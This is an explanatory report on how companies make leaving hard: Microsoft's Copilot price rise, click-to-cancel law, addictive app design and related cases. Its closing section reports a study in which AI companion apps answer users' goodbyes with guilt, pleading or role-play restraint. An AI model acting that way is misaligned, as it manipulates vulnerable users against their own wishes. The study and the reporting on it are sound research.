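Amazon allegedly obstructed people who wanted to leave, but a dispute over Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, concerns people who wanted to stay. Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel and other office software. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices from each customer's next renewal. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

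Besides paying more or leaving, existing customers could move to a "Classic" plan, which kept their old features and price without Copilot. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleges that Microsoft left this plan out of the two emails and the blog post explaining the change. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, subscribers could find the Classic plan only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The regulator sued in October 2025 on behalf of about 2.7 million customers.

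Here Microsoft offered its best deal on the cancellation page, where the customers who most wanted to keep the product were least likely to see it. As the ACCC points out, people depend on this software and would not cancel it lightly. Someone with years of documents in Microsoft's cloud storage has good reason not to press "Cancel subscription" unless they intend to leave. From January 2025 subscribers could switch Copilot off, but doing so did not restore the old price.

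How much this cost customers depends on how many would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. If one in ten would have, those customers overpaid by between A$11 million and A$13.5 million in total in the first year. The share could be much higher, since many people who want a word processor don't particularly want to pay extra for an AI assistant. But some would have liked Copilot, and others would have ignored a third email as they did the first two.

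According to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, Microsoft has since offered Australian subscribers a switch to Classic with a refund, but it is contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the law firm Maddocks, summarises Microsoft's defence. Microsoft accepts that the emails and the October blog post did not mention Classic. It argues that Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary product with no future AI features, and that such offers naturally belong on a cancellation page. It also says that its emails told people how to manage or cancel their subscriptions, and that a later blog post, in January 2025, described the Classic plans.

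Maddocks expects the court to find Microsoft's argument hard to accept, because a message that lists a customer's options but omits the cheapest can mislead even if the information is available elsewhere. That seems right, since the argument explains why Microsoft might show Classic to people who were leaving, but not why it told everyone else that they had to pay more or cancel.

The Australian court had not ruled by late July 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* (2026). By then, regulators in Italy and the UK had also opened investigations. British customers pay £25 a year more for a plan with Copilot than for the Classic version. The CMA is examining whether Microsoft told them enough before renewal, but it has not alleged that the company hid the cheaper plan until customers tried to cancel. The CMA has made no finding and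 has promised an update by the end of the year, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026).

### When does an extra step help the customer?

Companies say the steps regulators object to can be good for customers. A confirmation screen prevents accidental cancellations, and an offer may suit someone who was leaving only because of the price. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that after the settlement, Amazon said it works "incredibly hard" to make both joining and cancelling Prime "clear and simple".

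Companies have a sound case for one confirmation screen, but not for more. German law, the strictest in the news audit, allows the first button to lead to a page where the customer identifies her contract, may be asked for her reasons, and confirms. Only three of the eight German news sites in the audit had a cancellation process that short. On Substack, a newsletter platform, the process was that short for the Californian customer, who needed three clicks in total, while the Texan needed five.

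How much protection users need also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who cancels Prime by accident needs very little, because she can rejoin in a click or two. For someone about to delete ten years of photographs, a second warning or a waiting period would be reasonable. Amazon did the opposite, putting the most elaborate checks on a decision that customers could easily reverse.

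Retention offers are harder to judge because some customers benefit from them. An Australian who found the Classic plan, for example, kept her software and saved A$50 a year. But a company can also use the same offer to wear a customer down, and the page may look almost identical. The offer is more likely to be there to help if the button that completes the cancellation is on the same screen and just as easy to see, since people will take an attractive discount even when they can easily cancel.

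The company's own records could settle most of the remaining doubt. Some customers who reach an offer accept it, some refuse it and finish cancelling, and some close the page without doing either. Those who accept probably found something they wanted. If many of those who close the page return a month later and cancel, the screen mainly delayed them, and the company collected another payment from each.

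## How do always-on products make stopping harder?

Most people who use social media pay nothing for it, so they have no subscription that companies could make hard to cancel. The companies earn most of their money from advertising, and their income depends on how long people keep looking. Users can close an app in a second, but the company earns more if they don't think of closing it.

A stopping point is a moment, such as the end of a chapter or television episode, when use ends unless the user does something to continue. Subscribers face a larger version of this choice when their bank card expires and they have to update their details to keep the subscription. Many digital products have removed their stopping points, so a user who wants to leave has to stop in the middle of something.

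### How products lose their stopping points

Autoplay starts the next video a few seconds after the last one ends, so a viewer who does nothing keeps watching when she would otherwise stop. Auto-renewal also makes continuing the default, but a subscriber faces the decision once a month rather than every few minutes.

An endless feed, or "infinite scroll", loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page. Software called a recommender system chooses posts that it predicts will interest each user, so the next one is usually worth a glance. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes this supply of new videos as a reward that fuels the urge to scroll and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode".

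Streaks discourage users from taking a day off. An app counts the consecutive days someone has used it and resets the count to zero if she misses one. Snapchat keeps a count for each pair of friends, so a user who takes a break also ends her friend's streak. She loses only a number, but it grows with use, and a person with a 200-day streak may open the app at midnight just to protect it.

Notifications reach people who have already stopped using an app. Some are useful, like a message from a friend, and others mainly serve the company, like a suggestion to watch a popular video. Both make the phone buzz, and a user who silences the app completely to avoid the suggestions will also miss the messages.

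Some devices have no session to end. A smart speaker has to process sound constantly to catch the phrase that activates it. Its owner can mute or unplug it, but then it can't respond to speech. When someone wears a recorder, the other people in the room may have no control over it at all.

An update can also turn a setting back on after the user has turned it off. She then has to notice the change, find the setting and switch it off again, perhaps several times a year. The reset may be accidental, for instance if the new version can't read the old settings and falls back on the factory default, but it still favours the company when that default is "on".

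### Paying people to use their phones less

These features could increase use because people enjoy them or find it hard to stop. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure the second effect in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They recruited Android users through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

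The researchers define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A person has a self-control problem if she uses the app more than she would have chosen in advance. The researchers tested for each with a separate, randomly assigned treatment.

To test for habits, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes less a day than the control group, a 39% reduction. After the payments ended, they still used them 19 minutes less a day for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This suggests that habit drove some of their earlier use, because people who had only given up a pleasure for money should have gone straight back to it.

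To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people who ran out of time usually couldn't give themselves more that day. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Average use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

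The paper attributes a larger share of use, 31%, to self-control problems. This figure comes from a mathematical model of long-run use. Resisting an app today weakens the habit, which makes the app easier to resist tomorrow. In the model, these effects accumulate until a direct reduction of 22 minutes a day grows to 48 minutes.

The 31% is less certain than the 16% because it depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how people respond to incentives. Allcott and colleagues also caution that the experiment took place at the start of the coronavirus pandemic and that the participants had chosen to take part. The surveys helped participants set limits that matched their own ideal screen time, and the researchers suspect that the tool would have had less effect without that help.

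Participants seemed to benefit, though fairly narrowly. Both treatments made people less likely to report losing sleep to their phones or using them mindlessly, and those who received the payments also found it easier to concentrate. The payments had no statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

The experiment estimates how much people overuse these apps by their own standards. It doesn't show how much of that overuse a particular design causes, because it didn't switch off autoplay, endless feeds or any other single feature. Some overuse would presumably remain in a plainer app, since people also stay up too late reading novels.

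### Why would anyone pay for a limit?

Participants were willing to give up $4.20, on average, for three weeks of access to the time limits. Paying for a tool that only takes options away makes sense for someone who expects to be tempted. Similarly, most of the newspaper readers who refused an auto-renewing trial seem to have foreseen that they would forget to cancel.

People don't fully foresee the problem, however. The control group repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps over the next three weeks, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. The average error was only about six minutes a day, or 4%, so most people apparently knew roughly how long they would spend on their phones and did so anyway.

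If people will pay for limits, a social media company could in principle sell them, but it might not want to. A reduction of 22 minutes a day comes to 7.7 hours over three weeks, so $4.20 is about 55 cents for each hour avoided. A company that earns more than that from an hour of a user's attention would lose money selling her the limit at that price, and would probably lose more later as her habit weakened.

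No single social media company can sell a user a limit that covers its competitors' apps too. A limit on Instagram is worth less to a user who can move to YouTube when her time runs out. Apple and Google, which make phone software, offer free tools that can limit every app at once, but users can override them on the spot. Other firms sell stricter blockers for apps, email and websites. Allcott and colleagues conclude that there is still unmet demand for such tools.

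### AI features that arrive switched on

A company can also add a feature to a product people already use and leave them to work out how to remove it. Many companies have done this with AI assistants. In 2025, for example, European WhatsApp users could ignore the button for Meta's new assistant but had no setting to remove it.

Even where a switch exists, "off" can mean several things. Suppose Ruth's email provider adds an AI tool that summarises her messages and offers to draft replies. One setting might hide the summaries while the software keeps producing them. Another might stop the summaries but leave the button for drafting replies. A third might stop the provider from using her messages to improve its AI, without changing anything she sees. Ruth could use either of the first two settings, see the summaries disappear and reasonably think she had switched everything off.

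Users may also have to keep paying for a feature after they switch it off, as Australian subscribers did with Microsoft's Copilot. And switching off one feature doesn't switch off the next one the company adds.

A full off switch for AI features would have to stop the processing as well as hide the button, and also cover features the company hasn't released yet. Otherwise customers have to look for the settings again after each update. Companies may lack such a switch because separate teams build the features and nobody is responsible for connecting them. They also have a commercial reason not to build one. A company that has spent heavily on AI probably wants to show that many people use it, and it couldn't reach customers who turned everything off when it launched new features.

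For many people the harm is small. Someone who never presses an unwanted button may lose only a corner of the screen. The case for a full off switch is much stronger when a feature reads private messages, raises the price or interrupts people who have already declined it.

### Addictive design in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken it. The finding covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender system. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long children spend on it at night.

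TikTok already offers screen-time tools, but the Commission thinks they don't work well because users can dismiss them so easily. The phone experiment gives some support for this view, since its limits usually held until the next day. The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, including at night, change its recommender system and phase out infinite scroll.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The company could be fined up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

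In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), it wants Meta, which owns both, to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The article considers the legal basis contestable.

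In November the Commission issued further preliminary findings against TikTok. These concern its "For You" feed, which shows people more of whatever they have interacted with, even when the subject is sadness or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that a Commission official told journalists the investigation was "addressing a business model" built on engagement. Objecting to a business model goes further than objecting to one feature, and may be harder to turn into a precise order. TikTok can still contest the findings.

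### Verdicts and a settlement in the United States

American cases have moved faster and mostly concerned children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

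The woman's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay because US law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The verdict may be overturned if the appeal courts decide that a feed can't be separated from the posts in it. But in a different case in April, Massachusetts' highest court ruled that the protection does not automatically cover a company's own design decisions.

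The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, though many may never reach a jury. A second Los Angeles trial was due to test two teenagers' claims against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Meta settled with both, leaving Snap as the only expected defendant at the end of October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

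New Mexico won a larger case against Meta. A jury's findings in March led to a penalty of $375 million, and in August a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) explains that the state had also accused Meta of concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The sums therefore do not measure only the harm done by addictive design.

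The biggest change to the products comes from a settlement between Meta and nearly all the other states. A federal judge approved it on 26 August, and it could cost Meta about $17 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and they won't be able to use either app from midnight to six in the morning. Only a parent can lift either restriction. There will also be breaks after 15 minutes of continuous use and after 60 and 90 minutes in total, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

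Meta therefore has to put stopping points back into its apps, but it can keep the features that removed them. Teenagers will see prompts that let them turn off autoplay and the personalised feed. According to the US privacy group EPIC, parents will be able to make those choices the default. Autoplay stays on unless someone turns it off, and many teenagers will probably leave it on out of inertia, although a prompt is harder to overlook than a setting in a menu.

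Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* say the agreement relies too much on parents. That criticism is fair for autoplay, which a busy parent may never think about, but weaker for the two-hour limit, which stays in place if a parent does nothing.

The settlement also addresses the fear of losing users to rivals. Meta (2026) says the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Meta has an obvious interest in that, but it has a point, since a teenager locked out of Instagram at 8 p.m. can open TikTok. About 30% of the money is due only if those two companies accept matching restrictions and make their own payments, EPIC reports. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's Office's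 *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

Adults get none of these limits, although everyone in the phone experiment was an adult.

### When does heavy use mean that people like the product?

People spend a lot of time on things they enjoy, so a company that makes a better product should expect them to use it more. The phone experiment partly supports this defence. Even if self-control problems cause 31% of use, people would still choose the other 69% without them. And when participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they gave up, they still kept about 61% of their usual time, which suggests they valued much of it.

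Scientific American (2026) reports evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it at all. Moderate use may not be the cause, since teenagers with plenty of friends have more reason to be on social media. The finding is also weak evidence about someone who uses it for six hours a day.

Total time spent on a product doesn't show whether people want to use it that much, because enjoyment and compulsion both increase it. A better test is to ask people in advance how long they want to spend, then offer them a limit that they can't lift on impulse. If hardly anyone accepts, they probably want to use the product heavily. Most people in the phone experiment accepted, but they had volunteered for a study that measured their screen time and may have been unusually keen to cut down.

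A platform could test whether users want autoplay by turning it off for a random half of its adult users and letting everyone change the setting with one tap. If most of the people who lost autoplay turned it back on, that would be good evidence that they like it. If most people in both groups kept the setting they were given, their choices would be very weak evidence of what they want. The company could then have each group try the other version for a month before choosing. If most people chose autoplay after trying both, Meta would have a strong argument against the Commission's demand to turn it off by default.

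## What have click-to-cancel rules required and achieved?

Lawmakers have far more experience regulating subscriptions than autoplay. The United States has regulated some subscriptions since 1973. The central requirement of the recent "click-to-cancel" rules is that companies make leaving as easy as joining.

A duty to make cancelling as easy as signing up spares regulators from choosing a number of clicks that suits gyms, newspapers and phone apps alike. Each company sets its own standard when it designs its sign-up page, and it has a strong incentive to make signing up quick. Amazon let shoppers join Prime in one or two clicks, so a six-click cancellation process would be hard to defend under this rule.

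A company could try to justify a complicated cancellation process by keeping an equally complicated sign-up process, while giving most customers a shorter way to sign up. A group of law professors asked the FTC to ban this explicitly in its 2024 rule. The agency replied in *Negative Option Rule* (2024), which sets out and explains the rule, that the practice would already be illegal.

### What counts as "as easy"?

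Most click-to-cancel rules start by specifying the channels through which people can cancel. The FTC's 2024 rule required businesses to let people cancel the way they had joined, whether online or by phone, in no more time than joining had taken. For people who had joined in person, businesses also had to offer a remote option, such as a website or a free phone number. New York City's rule, in force since 1 October 2026, requires a business to accept cancellations through every channel where it accepts sign-ups.

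Rules differ more on retention offers, which American regulators call "saves". The FTC first proposed requiring companies to ask customers whether they wanted to hear an offer before making one, but dropped this requirement from the final rule. New York City allows offers as long as they don't obstruct or unreasonably delay the cancellation.

The FTC also dropped a proposed annual reminder. California requires one, according to *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule*, a guide for subscription businesses by the law firm Jones Day. New York City requires a reminder 15 to 45 days before the cancellation deadline, but only if the first paid term lasts at least a year and the renewal at least six months. Monthly subscribers there get a warning before the price changes or a free trial of more than a month ends, but no regular reminder that they are still paying.

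All these rules also require customers to agree to automatic renewal when they sign up. Some consumer groups wanted companies to ask again at the end of a free trial, so that customers would have to actively choose to continue. The FTC invited comments on requiring extra consent for trials but left it out of its rule.

Companies can therefore still treat a subscriber's silence after sign-up as consent to keep charging, so click-to-cancel helps people who have decided to leave much more than people who have forgotten they are paying. Faster cancellation does nothing for subscribers in the months when they aren't paying attention, which the card data suggest is most months. It would help more if people put off cancelling because they expect it to be unpleasant.

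### From book clubs to every subscription

The FTC wrote its first Negative Option Rule for businesses like book-of-the-month clubs. A club would announce its next selection, then send it with a bill to every member who hadn't declined. The 1973 rule made clubs disclose seven terms before anyone joined, including how to refuse a book and that members had at least ten days to do so. The rule covered only this kind of plan, and in 2024 FTC staff estimated that 25 sellers were still subject to it, according to the FTC's 2026 request for comment.

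Congress passed the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) in 2010. It requires anyone selling subscriptions online to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. Companies that break the law can face civil penalties and be made to compensate customers. But ROSCA doesn't define "simple", and it doesn't apply to a gym contract signed at the front desk.

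The FTC considered a broader rule in 2014 and decided that ROSCA and the agency's own telemarketing rule might be enough. Its enforcement power weakened in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that it could not recover money for consumers under a provision it had long relied on.

By then the FTC had started again. It asked for comments in 2019 and received 17, then proposed a rule in 2023 and received more than 16,000. In October 2024 it voted 3–2 for a rule covering all negative options in all media. The rule barred companies from misrepresenting important facts and required them to disclose the main terms before taking billing details, get separate consent to the renewal, and provide a simple way to cancel that stopped the charges immediately.

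### Why did the court strike down the FTC's rule?

Companies had until 14 July 2025 to comply fully. On 8 July, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole rule because the FTC had skipped a required step in the rulemaking process.

US law requires the FTC to publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives if a proposed change to a rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC estimated that its rule would have a smaller effect and didn't write one. An administrative law judge then heard evidence on the costs and disagreed with that estimate. The FTC had estimated that 106,000 businesses used negative options, so an average cost of about $940 each would reach $100 million. The judge calculated that, even at the lowest hourly rates, the total would stay below $100 million only if each business needed fewer than 23 hours of professional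 help, and found that unrealistic.

The FTC published only the final analysis that must accompany a finished rule. It argued in court that omitting the preliminary analysis had done no harm, because its lowest estimate of the rule's benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The judges reasoned that businesses had lost the chance to argue for cheaper alternatives earlier, and might have changed the outcome because the FTC's vote was so close. They also feared that an agency could avoid scrutiny in future by starting with an unrealistically low estimate of a rule's economic effect.

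The court did not decide whether the rule was too broad, or whether the FTC had shown that unfair practices were widespread enough to justify it. So the ruling is not evidence that requiring cancellation to be as easy as sign-up is a bad idea or beyond the FTC's powers.

The idea also has some support from both parties. Both Republican commissioners voted against the rule in 2024, yet the commission defended all of it in court after Republicans took control, as Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) notes. In January 2026 the FTC sent the White House a draft notice for a fresh attempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). (Gibson Dunn represented the businesses that defeated the first one.)

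The FTC published the notice in March and received about 100 comments. It may propose a new rule or do nothing, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). It doesn't seem to have proposed anything since, and ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that any new version will take years.

In the meantime, the FTC enforces the older laws. Between January 2025 and March 2026 it started five cases over negative options and approved six settlements, including Amazon's. Jones Day reports that in a case against NextMed, the FTC used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices to pursue much the same conduct that the lost rule had covered. The loss of the rule probably matters most for subscriptions sold in person and for honest companies that want to know what the law means by "simple".

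### State laws and New York City

About 30 states have their own versions of the rule, according to Skadden's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). A company that sells across the country can set up a different cancellation process for each state or use the one required by the strictest state for everyone. Jones Day recommends using the strictest state's process, which would extend California's protections to people in Texas. But companies don't always do this. The Wall Street Journal, for example, had separate cancellation processes for Californians and Texans.

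New York City's rule applies to almost anything a business sells on automatic renewal. It exempts banks, licensed alarm companies, sellers of service contracts and a few other businesses. The city received more than 100 complaints about difficult cancellations in 2025, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026). Most of the rule repeats New York State law. The main differences are in the ways a customer can cancel, the fines and the refunds, as Inside Privacy's *New York City Adopts Click to Cancel Rule* (2026) explains.

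Fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Whether they deter anyone depends on how the city counts violations. A single $525 fine for a badly designed page would be trivial for a large company, but $525 for every customer who got stuck on that page would be a serious expense.

The refunds may matter more. A company that breaks the rule owes the customer everything it charged her after her first attempt to cancel. Under the earlier estimate, a Prime member who gave up halfway through Iliad would pay another $68, which she could recover under a rule like this. She might struggle to prove that she had tried to cancel, since people who abandon a cancellation page don't get a confirmation email, but Amazon's records of who opened the page could help her.

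### Cancelling and withdrawing in Europe

European law distinguishes between withdrawing from a contract and cancelling it, which Americans tend to treat as the same thing. Withdrawing undoes a new contract, normally within 14 days, and the customer usually gets her money back, minus a charge for any service she asked to start early. Cancelling ends a contract that may have run for years, and it stops future charges without refunding past ones.

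Germany has required companies to provide a cancellation button since July 2022. If a company doesn't provide one, the customer can end the contract at any time without notice, even during a minimum term. But customers must know about this right to use it, and those who can't find a cancel button may not think to check the civil code.

Since June 2026, the EU has required companies that sell to consumers online to offer an electronic way to withdraw from a contract for as long as the right to withdraw lasts. This helps someone who regrets a purchase in the first two weeks but not someone who loses interest in month five, so it doesn't replace the German cancellation button.

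The UK combined the two approaches in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024. The act provides for reminders, a straightforward way to cancel, and cooling-off periods at the start and after some renewals. A cooling-off period after renewal especially helps inattentive customers, who often discover a subscription when they see the charge. Ministers decide when these provisions start, and they postponed the original target of spring 2026. The act also lets the CMA fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

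### How much is an easier exit worth?

The FTC estimated that its 2024 rule would be worth between $683 million and $5.5 billion a year to consumers and would cost businesses between $11 million and $92 million. Its calculation is mostly about time. It valued an hour of free time at $25.81, which is 82% of the average wage, and assumed cancelling online would take no more than a minute. A typical customer-service call lasts about six minutes, so someone who could cancel online instead of phoning would save about five minutes, worth a little over $2.

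| Change in how the customer cancels | Estimated benefit per cancellation |
|---|---|
| From phone to online | $2.17 to $2.39 |
| From online to simpler online | $0.46 to $0.67 |
| From phone to a quicker phone call | $1.74 to $2.17 |
| From in person or by post to online or phone | $0.46 to $312.82 |

The FTC then estimated that American adults would cancel roughly 362 million subscriptions a year, assuming that they hold about a billion and cancel 3% of them each month.

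The $312.82 in the table is based on complaints about gyms. The FTC imagined a member who makes three failed attempts to cancel, succeeds on the fourth, spends an hour on each and pays three unwanted monthly fees of $70. About 14.6 million people cancel a gym membership each year. If they all had that experience, the total would be more than $4.5 billion, which accounts for most of the FTC's top figure. Without this assumption, the rule would be worth less than $1 billion a year. Some gyms are surely that bad, but the FTC had only a few dozen complaints as evidence, and a trade association told it that many clubs already allow online cancellation.

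The figure for online cancellation is probably too low because it counts only a minute or so of the customer's time and ignores what people pay after they give up trying to cancel. If one attempt in 100 ended like the Prime example, with $68 in extra payments, the average loss would be 68 cents per attempt, slightly more than the FTC's highest estimate for the time saved. If one in seven did, as Amazon's leaked documents suggest for Iliad, the average loss would be nearly $10. Preventing these losses would mostly move money from companies to customers, so not all of it would be a gain to the economy.

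### Has cancelling become easier?

Companies never had to comply with the cancellation part of the FTC's 2024 rule, so it has no measured effect. New York City's rule is two months old. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that supported the city's rule, forecast that it would save the city's adults up to $162.5 million and at least 600,000 hours a year.

The best evidence on laws already in force comes from the audit of news sites, which used the same method in places with different laws. California's law seems to have made online cancellation available at The Wall Street Journal, where only the Texan customer had to phone to cancel. But the law apparently did little to shorten the process, since among customers who could cancel online, Californians needed almost as many clicks as Texans.

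The gap between joining and leaving was smallest in Germany, as one would expect if the German button worked. But the eight German sites may already have been simpler before the law, and most of them still had more steps than it allows. More than half the sites in the larger German check did not comply either, so the law alone was not enough to make most sites comply, at least in its first few months.

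Fewer clicks matter only if more people who want to leave manage to do so, and there is much less evidence about that. In its 2026 request for comment, the FTC asks the public how often people try to cancel and fail, how much they spend afterwards and how state laws have affected retention offers, which suggests that it lacks good figures on these questions.

The FTC received at least 33 complaints a day about negative options in late 2020 and more than 90 a day in 2025. ROSCA was in force throughout, so it clearly hasn't solved the problem. But the increase doesn't prove that cancelling became harder. People may have had more subscriptions, and many probably learned from the case against Amazon that they could complain.

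### What do businesses object to?

Cost was the main objection to the FTC's rule. A cable industry association estimated that compliance would cost each major operator $12 million to $25 million. That estimate was for the original proposal, and the FTC later removed the two parts businesses had called the most expensive, the annual reminder and the limits on retention offers. Even without those cuts, 27 companies would each have to spend $25 million every year to cancel out the FTC's lowest estimate of the rule's benefits.

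Small businesses have a better case. The International Carwash Association told the FTC that many of its members sell subscriptions and that offering any way to cancel other than in person could burden them. A car wash with one location may not have a website that can handle accounts. But the FTC's rule would have accepted cancellation by email, which costs almost nothing to offer. Rocket Money, a company that helps people cancel subscriptions, had also told the FTC about car washes that make customers go to a particular branch to cancel.

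Melissa Holyoak, one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, thought it generalised from complaints about particular industries to the whole economy. She warned that honest companies might stop offering automatic renewal even where customers like it. Some might have, but the rule would have cost least to companies that already let people leave easily, and would have made automatic renewal less attractive mainly to those that profit from customers who can't leave. It is harder to say whether the FTC had enough evidence to regulate every industry at once, and the court did not decide that question.

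Businesses also say that customers will miss out on discounts. In New York City, several industries feared that the draft rule would effectively ban retention offers, so the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection changed the wording to make clear that it would not. A ban would hurt customers who would happily stay at a lower price. A company can avoid most of that harm by advertising the discount before anyone tries to leave, as Microsoft could have done with its Classic plan.

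Of the objections to requiring that cancelling be as easy as joining, the risk of accidental cancellation is the hardest to answer. One confirmation screen before cancelling is reasonable, and a company whose sign-up takes four clicks has room for it. But if sign-up takes one click, a strict reading of the requirement would rule the screen out. The company could fix this by adding a confirmation screen to sign-up too, which would also help people who subscribe by accident.

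## Do AI companions hold on to users who try to leave?

Click-to-cancel rules deal with pages and buttons, but an AI companion can also discourage a user from leaving through conversation, by answering her goodbye with a reason to stay. She can still close the app, so a pleading reply blocks her less than a missing cancel button would. But it may add friction by making leaving feel rude or unkind.

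### What is a goodbye worth?

The number of companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025, according to figures that Rauh and colleagues cite. The companies behind them earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and each source of income gives them a slightly different reason to keep people talking.

Apps that carry ads earn more when people chat longer or more often. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad every time a user opens a chat, and shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters when the user closes the chat. Apps that limit free daily messages also gain from long chats, because users reach the limit sooner and have to pay to continue.

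The incentive to keep users chatting is less obvious with a flat monthly fee. The company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so subscribers who never chat cost it the least, like the gym members who had stopped going. But companion apps eventually lose many of their users, and a company may hope that people who talk more will stay subscribed for longer.

People often tell an AI companion when they are about to leave, whereas most website operators have to guess. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, Julian De Freitas, who studies these apps at Harvard Business School, calls a goodbye a "voluntary signal" and says a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use it.

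To measure how often users signal that they are leaving, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched real conversations for 60 common farewells. At least one appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 12% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share was also 12% in an earlier experiment in which people chatted with a companion every day for a week. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. So the goodbyes come mainly from the people who use the apps most.

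### How six apps replied

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times on each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time, and two of them independently judged whether each reply was an attempt to keep the user from leaving. They call such replies emotionally manipulative. "Clinging" is a more neutral word, since it leaves the motive open.

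| App | Clinging replies | Carried ads | Sold premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish it would be 31%. (An earlier abstract gave 43%, which the latest version has replaced.)

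Of the replies that tried to keep the user from leaving, 34% suggested that she was leaving too soon, which was the most common tactic. 21% implied that her departure would hurt the chatbot, 20% pressed her with questions, and 16% hinted at something she would miss, such as a selfie. In 13%, the character restrained her in role-play, for example by grabbing her arm. The last tactic, carrying on as if she hadn't said goodbye, appeared in 3%. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

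The two judges nearly always agreed on a reply's category, but that doesn't settle whether the reply is manipulative. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness. Even if replies like that didn't count, at least a quarter of the five apps' replies would still be clinging, and "Please don't leave, I need you!" is hard to read as innocent.

The audit used simulated users and covered only their first few minutes with a new companion. It shows what the apps do by default, before a companion has learned much about the user. Someone who has used an app for a year may face more or less pressure to stay.

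### Do people stay when a chatbot asks them to?

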